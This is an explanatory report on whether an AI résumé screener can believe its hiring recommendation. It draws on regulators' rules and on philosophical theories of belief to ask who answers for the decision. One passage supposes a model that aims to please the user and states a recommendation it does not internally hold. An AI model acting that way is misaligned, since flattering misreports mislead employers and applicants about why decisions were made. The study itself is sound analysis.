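# Can an AI system believe its hiring recommendation, and does the word affect who answers for the decision?

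## What a hiring recommendation is and who takes part in the decision

Employers sort job applications with software that takes in a résumé, written answers or an interview transcript and returns a score, a rank or a recommendation, usually before anyone at the company has spoken to the applicant. In 2025 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), contacted 37 employers about such tools. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, these employers used them mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate roles, where applicants have little to put on a résumé. Newer tools run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. These tools can also give a reason for the score in a sentence, sometimes in the first person. Does such a system believe what it writes, and does the word "believe" change who has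 to answer for the hiring decision?

This report uses an invented case to examine both questions. A vendor sells a résumé screener to an employer looking for a software engineer. The screener gives candidate A 82 points out of 100 and candidate B 76, and outputs the sentence "I believe A is the stronger candidate, mainly for her skills." A recruiter at the employer invites A to an interview and rejects B.

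### From training data to a rejection

Long before the system produced the 82, somebody chose what it would learn from. Older tools are statistical models that learn from records in which each row is a worker and one column measures how that worker did on the job. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that people pick both the rows and the columns. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors and found that eight built their assessments on data from the client's own past and current employees. Such data leave out everyone the employer turned away. Nobody knows how those people would have performed, so the model favours applicants who resemble the ones already hired.

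The model learns to predict one column of data, called the target, and choosing it means turning a vague wish for "good workers" into something countable. If a police department chooses arrests, the model will put applicants who are likely to make arrests at the top. Raghavan and colleagues report that vendors in 2019 generally left this choice to clients, who chose measures such as performance reviews, sales figures or length of stay. *FairTargetSim* (2024) adds that employers usually don't name the traits they want but point to certain current employees as "good". *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) compares the main options. Past screeners' scores are plentiful but are only a proxy for quality. Using hiring managers' scores makes the model agree with the people who will see its shortlist next, but somewhat reduces diversity. Job performance records give the most accurate predictions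 but no direct control over how closely the model duplicates the managers' taste. In this older kind of system, then, "stronger" would mean whatever the employer and the vendor had chosen as the target.

A language model's hiring criteria usually come from the prompt, the written instructions sent with the résumé. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), people wrote the whole prompt, which instructed the model to act as a hiring evaluator, listed what to weigh (skills, industry experience, seniority, education), forbade judgments on race, gender and other protected attributes, and asked for a final score. In the commercial system behind *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), recruiters' feedback also shaped the prompt, though the feedback was sparse and each recorded value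 came from a single recruiter.

Somebody also decided that the output should be a score out of 100 rather than, say, a yes or no. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tried six forms of output on four language models, using 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs. The same score meant different things in different models. For each model, the researchers looked for the cutoff that best reproduced its own "shortlist" and "reject" answers, and the cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73. B's 76 would be far above the cutoff in one model and just above it in another. The form of output also matters within a single model. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from an engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but its yes-or-no answer remained "shortlist" every time.

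The employer also sets a threshold, the score below which an application goes no further. Here it is 70, so both candidates get through. If the employer had chosen 80, the software would have rejected B, even though the model, the résumé and the score of 76 would have been the same. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a score below the employer's threshold may end an application before any recruiter can look at it.

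The system then ranks A above B, either by sorting the scores or by comparing the two résumés directly. Direct comparison requires putting one résumé first in the prompt, and people may not notice that they are choosing the order. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them picked the weaker résumé more often than the stronger one when the weaker one came second.

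Older screening models, such as the support vector machines and random forests that *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) mentions, return a number or a category. If anyone said that such a model "thought" candidate A was better, a person chose that verb. A language model's output can include the verb. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) lists writing reasons for each criterion among the tasks that language models have taken on in recruitment since 2023. But in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) used language models only to compute how similar each résumé was to a job description, so the models wrote no sentences. The researchers then kept the top 10%, a cutoff they chose themselves.

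When a tool gives its recommendation as a sentence, people have influenced the wording. One prompt in *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) told a model to "decide" which of two profiles was the better match and to return the number 1 or 2 with a very short summary. The vendor in the case could probably replace "I believe A is the stronger candidate" with "A scores higher on the listed skills" by adding a line to its prompt, without changing the scores of 82 and 76. But the words "mainly for her skills" make a claim about what produced the score, and that claim can be false even if A is the better engineer. Roy and colleagues compared stated reasons with résumés in their own tests and note that this does not establish whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation.

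A person is then supposed to review the recommendation. UK law has special safeguards for significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires someone who can influence the outcome before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the model does not count, because that happens long before anyone applies. The ICO describes a manager whose screen marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Similarly, if the recruiter studied A's application but dismissed B's because of the 76, only the decision about A could count as having meaningful human involvement.

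Surveys differ on how often employers reject candidates without human review. Kyra Wilson, lead author of a University of Washington study in which reviewers largely followed a simulated system's recommendations, cites a survey where 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. The ICO cites another, of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. The surveys are not directly comparable, but there is some reason to doubt employers' own descriptions. Most of the 37 employers that the ICO contacted thought the rules on automated decisions probably did not apply to them, but according to the ICO's *Introduction* to its findings, the rules did apply to 16 of them. The tools are also meant to reduce how much recruiters read. LinkedIn claims that its Hiring Assistant cuts the number of profiles a recruiter reviews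 by 62%, according to Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time*.

Finally, the employer writes to B. If the rejection was fully automated, UK law entitles B to know that, to contest the result and to ask for a human to review it. An employer that believes its recruiter made the decision will not think to mention these rights, and the ICO found that many such employers had not mentioned them.

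### Belief, credence, preference, intention

A *belief* is the attitude we have when we regard something as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). Here, the belief is that A is the stronger candidate. A recruiter who holds it still believes it while thinking about something else, because belief in this sense needs no active reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) makes this point and also notes that "believe" can suggest uncertainty in everyday English, but not as philosophers use the term. Many readers will take the vendor's sentence, "I believe A is the stronger candidate", as a softer claim than "A is the stronger candidate". Theories of belief differ on what else a state must do to count as a belief.

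*Credence* is belief by degrees, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A recruiter who thinks it 70% likely that A is the stronger candidate has a credence of 0.7. The 82 is a mark on a suitability scale, not a credence. Nobody can calculate the probability that A is better than B from scores of 82 and 76 without checking how often a six-point gap picks out the better worker. Roy and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that scoring "partially elicits the internal belief a model has", because their experiments measure how scores respond to qualifications, not what the model believes.

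A *preference* is a disposition to choose one option over another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* draws a related contrast between beliefs, which are true or false, and desires, which are satisfied or not. The recruiter could believe that A is stronger and still prefer B because B can start on Monday. An *intention* is a commitment to bring something about, and it guides the agent's later actions. A recruiter who intends to interview A writes to her, books a room and stops offering that hour to others.

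### Recommendation and decision

A *recommendation* favours an option but leaves a further step to someone else, whereas a *decision* settles what happens to the candidate. "A is the stronger candidate" is a recommendation as long as the recruiter still has to act on it. The wording cannot guarantee that a person will take that further step. Roy and colleagues observe that a blunt "shortlist" may go to a human for approval, while a modest list of qualifications found and missing may feed straight into an automatic rule. Zhao and Wei distinguish a system's capability from its authority, which they divide into four levels: it may observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, or carry the action out. For example, a system that is able to email candidate B a rejection may not have permission to send it.

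In New York City's rules on hiring software, *§ 5-300 Definitions* classes scores, tags, rankings and recommendations as "simplified output". Such output substantially assists or replaces human discretion if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. This test depends on how the employer uses the output, so it is the same whether the recruiter saw a score of "82" or a recommendation worded "I believe".

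The ICO's use of "decision" is narrower in one respect. Some employers first ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK, and filter out everyone who answers no. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, because a fixed rule produced it without any "consideration, evaluation or analysis" of the applicant's information. It is willing to count a rejection based on a fit score. So a regulator already describes software in words close to mental ones, without taking a position on whether software has a mind.

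### Responsibility, accountability, liability

Someone is morally *responsible* for an outcome if others can fairly praise or blame them for it. The recruiter who rejected B after a glance may deserve some blame, and so may the manager who gave the recruiter one afternoon to review 400 applications.

*Accountability* depends more on a party's position. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an organisation. If B complains to the ICO, the employer is the actor and the ICO is the forum. If the employer demands to know why the screener favoured A, the vendor is the actor and the employer is the forum. Under this definition,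 supplying information is not enough. The clause "mainly for her skills" gives the recruiter information, but it is not an account of B's rejection until some party has to justify it and answer questions.

*Legal liability* is exposure to a remedy that a court or regulator can impose, such as damages. Raghavan and colleagues explain that in the United States, employers bear the ultimate legal responsibility for their hiring decisions under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. The federal agency that enforces Title VII stated in 2022 guidance that using AI does not change this responsibility. The guidance was removed in January 2025, but Wilson and Caliskan note that the discrimination laws did not change. Vendors may face claims too, as in Mobley v. Workday, where a rejected applicant sued the software company. A party can also be liable without being to blame. B's employer,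 for example, might owe damages for a screening practice that nobody there meant to be unfair.

### Two questions about one sentence

Whether the screener believes its recommendation depends on facts about the screener and on what belief is. How saying "believes" would affect accountability is a separate question about the vendor, the employer, the recruiter and those who may hold them to account.

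B wants to know why the application failed. Even if the screener believes, in the fullest sense, that A is the stronger candidate, that doesn't tell B who must reply. The employer still set the threshold and let a recruiter reject people at a glance, and the vendor still wrote the prompt. A human consultant could sincerely tell the employer "I believe A is the stronger candidate," and the hire would still be the employer's decision. If the screener believes nothing, B still has the same complaint, because the ICO's test is whether a person could have changed the outcome, and New York's is how much weight the output had.

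Holding the employer liable would also not settle whether the screener had believed anything. A tribunal could order the employer to compensate B without hearing any evidence on the philosophy of mind.

The answers may still be related. If only something with beliefs can deserve blame, a screener without beliefs cannot deserve it. The word "believe" can also have effects whether or not it is accurate. A recruiter who reads "I believe" above B's name may feel slightly less responsible for turning B down. Whether blame requires belief is a matter for argument, but testing the word's effect on recruiters would take an experiment.

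## What theories of belief say about a machine's recommendation

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a belief, in people as much as in machines, so they would look for different evidence that the screener has one. Those who think beliefs are internal states would look inside the model for one about A, while those who think beliefs are patterns of behaviour would check what the screener recommends when given the same two résumés tomorrow or in the reverse order. Neither group should accept the words "I believe" as proof, since the vendor may have chosen them.

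### An internal state about candidate A

Representationalism is the view that a belief is an internal state that stands for a proposition and plays the right causal role. In a language model, the obvious place to look for such a state is the activations, the temporary patterns of numbers that the network produces as it processes a text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, review the main accounts of what makes a state stand for something and argue that language models can satisfy all of them.

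On *informational* accounts, a state can stand for something only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given that state, under suitable background conditions. Few judgments about engineers would meet this standard, whether software or a recruiter made them. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more likely. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read it from a model's activations. Probes have recovered the positions on an Othello board, with an error rate of 1.7%, from a model trained only on lists of moves.

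A model can carry information that it never uses. For example, a probe might find A's years of experience in the activations even though they have no effect on the ranking. For Jerry Fodor, a state must have causal power over behaviour to count as a belief. Researchers can test for this by editing the activations and watching the output, which worked in the Othello model. For the screener, they would have to find the state that is thought to represent "A is the stronger candidate", alter it, and see whether the recommendation switches to B. Fodor also required the effects to follow ordinary reasoning. If a system represents A as stronger and has room for one interview, it should propose A. Goldstein and Levinstein find evidence of such reasoning in models but also some failures, including signs that the Othello model relies on thousands of separate rules of thumb.

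On *structural* accounts, internal states represent things only if the relations among the states mirror the relations among those things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Internal states that placed 400 applicants in order of ability would meet this condition. But Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone does not fix what a state is about. Ranking the applicants by ability might give nearly the same order as ranking them by the fame of their last employer, so the same states could fit either ranking.

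The *teleosemantic* account is the hardest to apply to hiring. It holds that what a state represents depends on why natural selection, or something like it, kept that state. Toads, for example, have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with those states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays a similar role to natural selection, because it keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors. But developers train a language model first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, so a state that survived this training may represent "recruiters would call A the stronger candidate" rather than "A is the stronger candidate". An older statistical model that writes no text but learned from job performance records might more plausibly represent performance.

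Some critics think a model that takes in only text can't have beliefs about the world, because it has no contact with what the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause text about cats, which in turn causes the model's activations. Likewise, A's career shaped her résumé, which shaped the screener's activations. The recruiter also has only the résumé at this stage. A state can also represent something that didn't cause it. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, A's skills could cause both the screener's state and the work she later does.

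A person can represent a proposition without believing it, for instance by supposing it for the sake of argument. A belief also has to guide what the believer does. Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have the necessary dispositions to act. They don't think lacking a body rules out such dispositions, because a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. But users set these agents' goals, each session starts afresh, and training seems to leave inconsistent tendencies that shift with the prompt.

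Goldstein and Levinstein take the problem of instability most seriously. A small change in the question can produce very different behaviour, as the order of the résumés did in the tests by Roy and colleagues. If the screener favours whoever comes second, it is hard to see how a belief about A could be guiding it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains its shifting answers, and what it says differs from what it believes. Then the screener might represent B as the stronger candidate but still write that A is stronger, because the recruiter's notes were warmer about A.

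Grace Helton argued that people believe something only if they could give it up in the face of strong evidence. This may count against a deployed model having beliefs, because its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during use. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models adapt within a conversation. If the recruiter adds that A forged her degree, the screener may well lower her score. It will have lost this information by the next session, but people also forget what they have learned.

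They leave the question of belief open, but think representationalists can settle it more easily than anyone who relies on behaviour, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* disputes this advantage, arguing that identifying an internal state as a belief, rather than a desire or an intention, also takes evidence about how the system behaves. Researchers don't even agree on whether models internally mark statements as true or false, and Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four criteria that a belief-like state would have to meet. On the representationalist view, then, the screener could believe that A is the stronger candidate, but finding out would mean examining both its internal states and its choices.

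### Dispositions, and belief with an asterisk

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and respond as if it were true, so they don't need to find any particular state inside the screener. Eric Schwitzgebel calls his version *superficialism*, because on his view whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on brain states or low-level architecture. His *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* models belief on personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act and react as extraverts do, even if their brain turned out to be very strange.

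Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes dispositions to feel and to reason as well as to act. A recruiter who believes that A is the stronger candidate will say so if asked and will put her forward for the interview (behavioural dispositions). The recruiter will also feel surprised if A fails a simple coding test (a phenomenal disposition, meaning one that involves conscious experience) and will infer that rejecting her would be a mistake (a cognitive disposition). These dispositions take effect only if nothing interferes, so a recruiter who keeps quiet because A's former boss is in the room still has the belief.

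Schwitzgebel's main argument for this is practical. We care what other people believe because we care what they will do, feel and conclude, and their internal architecture matters to us only because it supports those things. Suppose we met creatures with our dispositions but completely different insides, and invented the word "schmelief" for their version of belief. We would soon want a third word for what we have in common with them, and that word would be the useful one. Critics such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find this approach unscientific and want to define belief by its underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel replies that their approach yields a science of human or mammalian belief, and that it would be hasty to rule out belief in aliens or machines just because they are built differently.

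An employer who asks whether a human consultant really believes in A probably has concerns like Schwitzgebel's, such as whether the consultant would stand by the recommendation under questioning or bet on it. But the requirement of conscious experience counts against the screener. On Schwitzgebel's view, an entity with no experiences could at best be an in-between case, with only some of what belief involves. Schwitzgebel also expects experts to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time, which may delay any verdict that depends on it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) separates the two questions, allowing more readily for beliefs and desires in language models than for consciousness.

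To avoid waiting, Schwitzgebel introduces *belief\**, which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. There are five conditions for a language model. Applied to the running case, the screener believes\* that A is the stronger candidate if:

- it consistently says so, or something equivalent, when someone asks directly;
- it often says so, or something that fits, when the point bears on another answer, such as whom to interview first;
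- it rarely denies it, pleads ignorance, or denies something that plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it, together with its other beliefs\*, when they matter to what it is about to write;
- these dispositions stay fairly stable unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

When Schwitzgebel tried the leading models of early 2025, their answers were often inconsistent. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes below. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese, answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. Models of that generation gave very stable answers about common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these particular inconsistencies are weak evidence about a screener built in late 2026.

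The contrast between waffles and Paris is still useful, though. Countless documents state that Paris is the capital of France, but none states that A is a better engineer than B, and a change of wording could close a gap of six points. The vendor could test how stable the recommendation is by running the comparison 100 times with the résumés in both orders and the instructions rephrased. "Believes\*" seems a fair description if A wins 97 times and loses her lead when someone adds that she forged her degree, but not if she wins only 58 times.

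Schwitzgebel draws no line between 58 and 97. The conditions for belief are deliberately vague, like those for being an extravert, and the description only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. That is reasonable in conversation but awkward in hiring, where the vendor, the employer and B may have different purposes. The asterisk is another difficulty, because people don't pronounce it. Schwitzgebel predicts that they will drop it, as the vendor's sentence already does, and that the meaning of "belief" will shift until asking whether robots "really" believe sounds like a quibble.

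### Treating the screener as a rational agent

People say that their phone thinks they are in the car park. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. We predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and expecting it to act on them. Anyone can take this stance for convenience, but interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well enough.

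On this view, we have to attribute beliefs and desires together, because what an action reveals about one depends on the other. If we assume the screener wants the better engineer, its recommendation of A suggests that it believes A is the better engineer. If we assume it wants the recruiter's approval, the same recommendation suggests only that it believes the recruiter will like A. To tell these interpretations apart, we would need cases where the two desires lead to different recommendations. For instance, the vendor could add a note that the recruiter enjoyed talking to B, which has no bearing on B's skills, and see whether the recommendation changes.

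*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable interpretationist theories imply that language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires. It reaches the same conclusion for "narrow" dispositionalism, which leaves out the conscious experiences that Schwitzgebel includes. The best-known difficulty with many of these theories is that they also imply that simpler systems have beliefs. A thermometer, for example, acts rather as if it believed that the room is at 20 degrees. If a spreadsheet sorts applicants by score and puts A above B every time, we can predict this from the sort command just as well as by saying that the spreadsheet believes A is better, and more simply.

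*Pure* interpretationists hold that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. *Supplemented* interpretationists add background conditions, partly in response to cases like the thermometer. The choice between the two views matters more for a résumé screener than for a capable agent. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* calls the stance practically indispensable to anyone who evaluates language models by their behaviour. That makes sense, because nobody can predict a long answer by tracing billions of numbers by hand. A tool that returns one score and one sentence gives its users much less to predict.

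Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) defend a version of interpretationism on which each conversation with an AI system has its own agent. Their version is meant to handle a system that recommends candidate A in the morning and candidate B in the afternoon, since no single set of beliefs and desires will fit both recommendations. In a comment on pauldfr's newsletter, Goldstein blames much of the talk of personas and role play on a misguided search for one set of beliefs that belongs to the model as a whole. If Goldstein and Lederman are right, recommendations made in separate conversations can conflict because two agents disagree, without either agent contradicting itself.

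*Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* also applies the intentional stance to each conversation separately, but for practical reasons and without assuming that models have minds. Anyone who holds that machines literally have beliefs must then support each attribution with evidence from a single conversation. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps in a session, and any of them could show that the interpretation is wrong. The screener's session might consist of a prompt, a number and a sentence, and dozens of different sets of beliefs and desires would fit that evidence.

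### Shanahan's doubts and the agents of 2026

Murray Shanahan thinks it is harmless to say in the ordinary way that a phone "believes" something, but risky to say it of a language model, because users of a fluent system may forget that the word is a figure of speech. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) recommends repeatedly reminding ourselves how the systems work. A *bare* model receives a piece of text and produces words that are likely to come next. If it completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", it has produced a likely word but hasn't shown that it knows where Burundi is. By the same reasoning, a bare model that receives two résumés and the beginning of a hiring report is continuing the report, not judging A to be the stronger candidate.

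Shanahan separates the bare model from the system around it. A simple chatbot adds software that manages the turns of the conversation. It at least makes sense to ask whether this whole system has beliefs, but Shanahan's answer is still no. A system with beliefs about the world must be able to update them appropriately in light of evidence from the world, and a simple chatbot has only its exchange of text with the user. "Belief" becomes a little less misleading once the system can consult outside sources and correct itself. The word can also fit better for systems with cameras or robot bodies, depending on how they work. Shanahan is cautious even about a robot that fetched sponges on request, because its language model learned to speak from text alone and not by doing things with people.

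In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner warn that this style of argument can commit a "redescription fallacy": inferring from models' initial training to predict words that predicting words is all they do. This inference leaves out later training for other goals, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Shanahan did consider later training. If human raters reward certain answers, the model produces words that are both likely and likely to please raters, and Shanahan regards this as the same activity, slightly skewed. That description may be accurate without ruling out belief, just as a complete account of a recruiter's neurons wouldn't show that the recruiter believes nothing about A.

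In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system is built, from "shallow" ones, such as belief and desire, which depend little on it. If belief is shallow, explaining how an AI screener works doesn't rule out that it believes its recommendation. Shevlin suggests that it may be reasonable to attribute belief-like states to language models in a limited way, since such states come in degrees and along several dimensions. The screener could then be more of a believer than a thermometer but less of one than the recruiter.

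Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the sceptical approach in *Going Whole Hog*, their 2025 defence of AI cognition. Most philosophers in this debate pick a theory of belief and check whether models satisfy it. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, Cappelen and Dever instead argue directly from what models do, concluding that models have beliefs and desires because they answer questions and make suggestions. On this argument, the screener has beliefs and desires because it suggests inviting A.

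A sceptic will reply that "suggests" already assumes the point in dispute. Spelling checkers also suggest corrections, and few people conclude that they hold opinions about spelling. Cappelen and Dever can answer that a language model, unlike a spelling checker, will also explain its suggestion, defend it, and withdraw it when the recruiter points out a mistake. This reply is strong for systems that do all three, but it again raises the question of how stable their answers are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than Shanahan in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, denying that the sentence about A has any literal meaning.

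Shanahan's argument about bare models doesn't carry over to every AI system of late 2026. The screener in the running case is close to the simple chatbot. It reads text, returns text and has no way of finding out whether A's résumé is true. But a vendor could now sell a recruiting agent that opens A's public code, runs it, finds that she copied most of it, and lowers her score from 82 to 60. Coding agents already work like this when they run tests and repair what fails. Such a recruiting agent would seek evidence from outside the conversation and revise its claims to match, which Shanahan said simple chatbots couldn't do.

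Shanahan's remaining reason for caution is that people learn language by living among other speakers in a shared world, and language models don't. Using tools doesn't change how an agent learned to write. But belief may not require learning language this way. Most people are comfortable saying that a dog believes its ball is behind the sofa, even though dogs never join a community of speakers.

Goldstein and Levinstein's other reservations about agents also look weaker in an office. A user sets the agent's goals, but an employer sets the recruiter's goals too, and the recruiter is looking for an engineer only because a manager asked for one. Agents start each session blank partly because of product design, since a vendor can save an agent's notes and load them next time. The agent's tendency to shift with the prompt is a more serious problem. An agent that checks A's code but ranks her by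 the order of the files has better evidence than the screener, but it may not believe its recommendation any more than the screener does.

If Shanahan is right, the sentence "I believe A is the stronger candidate" can be more or less misleading depending on what the model is connected to. It would be less misleading at an employer that connects the model to code repositories and a reference-checking service than at one that uses the same model only to score résumés.

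David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* offers a way to postpone the dispute by describing the systems we talk to as *quasi-agents* with *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself in exactly this way, but Chalmers defines only the new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Schwitzgebel's belief\* serves a similar purpose but comes with a list of dispositions to check.

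Chalmers thinks that today's models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, but accepts that in some areas they are too inconsistent to have any. A screener whose choice depends on the order of the résumés would have no quasi-belief about who is stronger, however confident it sounds. Saying that a screener "quasi-believes" that A is stronger does not mean that it only half believes this, or that it lacks a real belief. Either claim would need a separate argument.

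### Which entity would hold the belief?

"The screener" can refer to several things, so anyone who uses a theory to attribute beliefs to it has to say which one has them. The *base model* is what developers have after the first stage of training. Millière and Buckner describe it as a completion engine, good at continuing text in plausible ways but bad at following instructions. If it is given a report that begins by praising B, it will probably go on praising B, so it seems a poor candidate for having an opinion about A. The finished model, after further training, has steadier habits, but thousands of employers may be using it at once on different applicants. It may rank A first in one company's session without having received her résumé in another's.

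The hardware is no better a candidate for what we talk to, because providers spread requests over many identical servers, and different machines may answer successive messages in one conversation. Chalmers concludes that we talk to a "thread", a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* compares a thread to an online shopping cart. Machines around the world may store and update the cart, but the customer deals with one persistent cart, and nobody thinks it is unreal just because it has no single location.

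Many screeners would process each résumé in a separate conversation. One conversation gives A 82 points, another gives B 76, and ordinary software sorts the scores. If the believer is a conversation, nothing in this process has believed that A is stronger than B. One conversation perhaps believed that A was a good match, and the other believed something similar about B. For any conversation to be a candidate for holding the comparative belief, the vendor would have to put both résumés, or at least both results, into it. Whether the screener can believe its own recommendation may therefore depend on how the vendor arranged the calls to the model, which the recruiter can't see.

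A *persona* could last longer than a conversation. The vendor might name the tool "Robin", instruct it to act as an experienced technical recruiter, and keep its manner the same with every applicant. Some users of ordinary chatbots report that a named individual, with its own beliefs and projects, gradually emerged from their conversations. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) dates the rise of such reports to an especially flattering version of GPT-4o in early 2025.

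Jonathan Birch argues that these characters are projections in the user's mind. Several models may contribute to a character within one conversation, so Birch finds no single thing with a mind that the character could be. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reject this view and argue that characters could plausibly have minds that persist. If Birch is right, Robin believes nothing about A, and a vendor that sends easy résumés to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model would illustrate why. Calling Robin role play doesn't fully settle whether there is a belief either, because, as Shevlin points out, role play normally presupposes somebody who plays the role. An actor who plays a recruiter has opinions of their own, so if Robin is only a role, we can still ask whether anything is playing it and what that thing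 believes.

### Belief as a probability

Decision theorists require less of a belief than any of these philosophers do. For them, an agent's beliefs are a probability distribution over the ways things might be. This distribution combines with the agent's utilities, or values, to explain its choices. The agent may be a person, a company or an idealised figure in a proof.

Let p be the screener's credence that A is the stronger candidate. Let L_A be the loss from rejecting A if A is stronger, and L_B the loss from rejecting B if B is stronger. Choosing A has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_B, and choosing B has an expected loss of p × L_A. If p is 0.7 and the two losses are equal, A is the better choice, because 0.3 is less than 0.7. Suppose the system reports 0.7 and recommends B anyway. Either it treats wrongly rejecting B as more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as wrongly rejecting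 A, or it did not base its choice on the number it reported. Researchers can try to tell which by collecting many reports and choices. They can't use the 82 for this, because it is not a credence.

Even this use of the word meets objections. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman (2026) recounts, "more or less" as overheard, a talk on how language models make medical decisions. When the speaker mentions the models' "reported beliefs", someone objects that models may not have beliefs as people do. The speaker offers "subjective distributions", which draws the objection that "subjective" implies experience. "Belief-like representation" and "pseudo-probability vectors" are also challenged, and time runs out before the speaker can present the results.

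The joke mocks the audience, but Hullman did not dismiss their worry. When a reader objected in the comments that "belief" invites people to think of a language model as a person, Hullman replied that the speaker faced a real dilemma. "Belief distribution" is the conventional name for the probabilities that an agent reports in a decision problem, and Hullman had never seen anyone object to it for idealised rational agents. A speaker at a decision theory seminar can define the term, but a recruiter who reads "I believe A is the stronger candidate" gets no definition and is unlikely to take the sentence as a report of a probability distribution.

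The table applies each view to that sentence, on the assumption that a single conversation contained both résumés.

| Theory | What belief requires | Verdict on "A is the stronger candidate" |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism, as Goldstein and Levinstein apply it | An internal state that stands for the proposition and guides behaviour | Possible; open until someone finds the state and shows that it steadily guides the choice |
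| Dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | Dispositions to act, infer and feel as if the proposition were true | At best an in-between case if the screener has no conscious experience |
| Belief\* (Schwitzgebel) | The same dispositions without the conscious experience | Yes, if A stays ahead when the order and wording change |
| Interpretationism (Dennett; Goldstein and Lederman) | Behaviour that beliefs and desires predict well enough | Plausible for an agent that takes many steps; weakly supported for a single score and sentence |
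| Quasi-belief (Chalmers) | Behaviour interpretable as that of a believer | Yes, if the choice is consistent; real belief remains an open question |
| Scepticism about bare models (Shanahan) | The ability to check claims against the world and revise them | No for the screener; less misleading for an agent that can test A's code |
| Direct argument from behaviour (Cappelen and Dever) | Answering questions and making suggestions | Yes |
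| Decision theory (Hullman) | A probability that, with utilities, explains choices | Yes, in this thin sense, if the system's probability for A fits its choices; a score of 82 is not enough |

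## Whether recommending requires belief, preference or intention

A recruitment consultant who earns a larger fee for placing A can tell an employer "I recommend A" while thinking that B is the better engineer. That is dishonest, but it is still a recommendation. If people can recommend a candidate they don't believe is the best, perhaps the screener can recommend A whichever theory of belief is right.

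### What people express when they recommend

The philosopher John Searle's 1969 book *Speech Acts* analyses advising, promising and other things that people do by speaking. According to Indiana University's summary, someone who gives advice suggests a future action that they believe will benefit the hearer. That belief is the *sincerity condition* of advising, the state of mind that a speaker expresses by giving advice. Here the hearer is the recruiter, acting for the employer, so the belief is that interviewing A will benefit the employer. This differs slightly from the belief in the vendor's sentence. A consultant could think A is the stronger candidate but also think the interview would be a waste of time, because A is sure to turn the job down.

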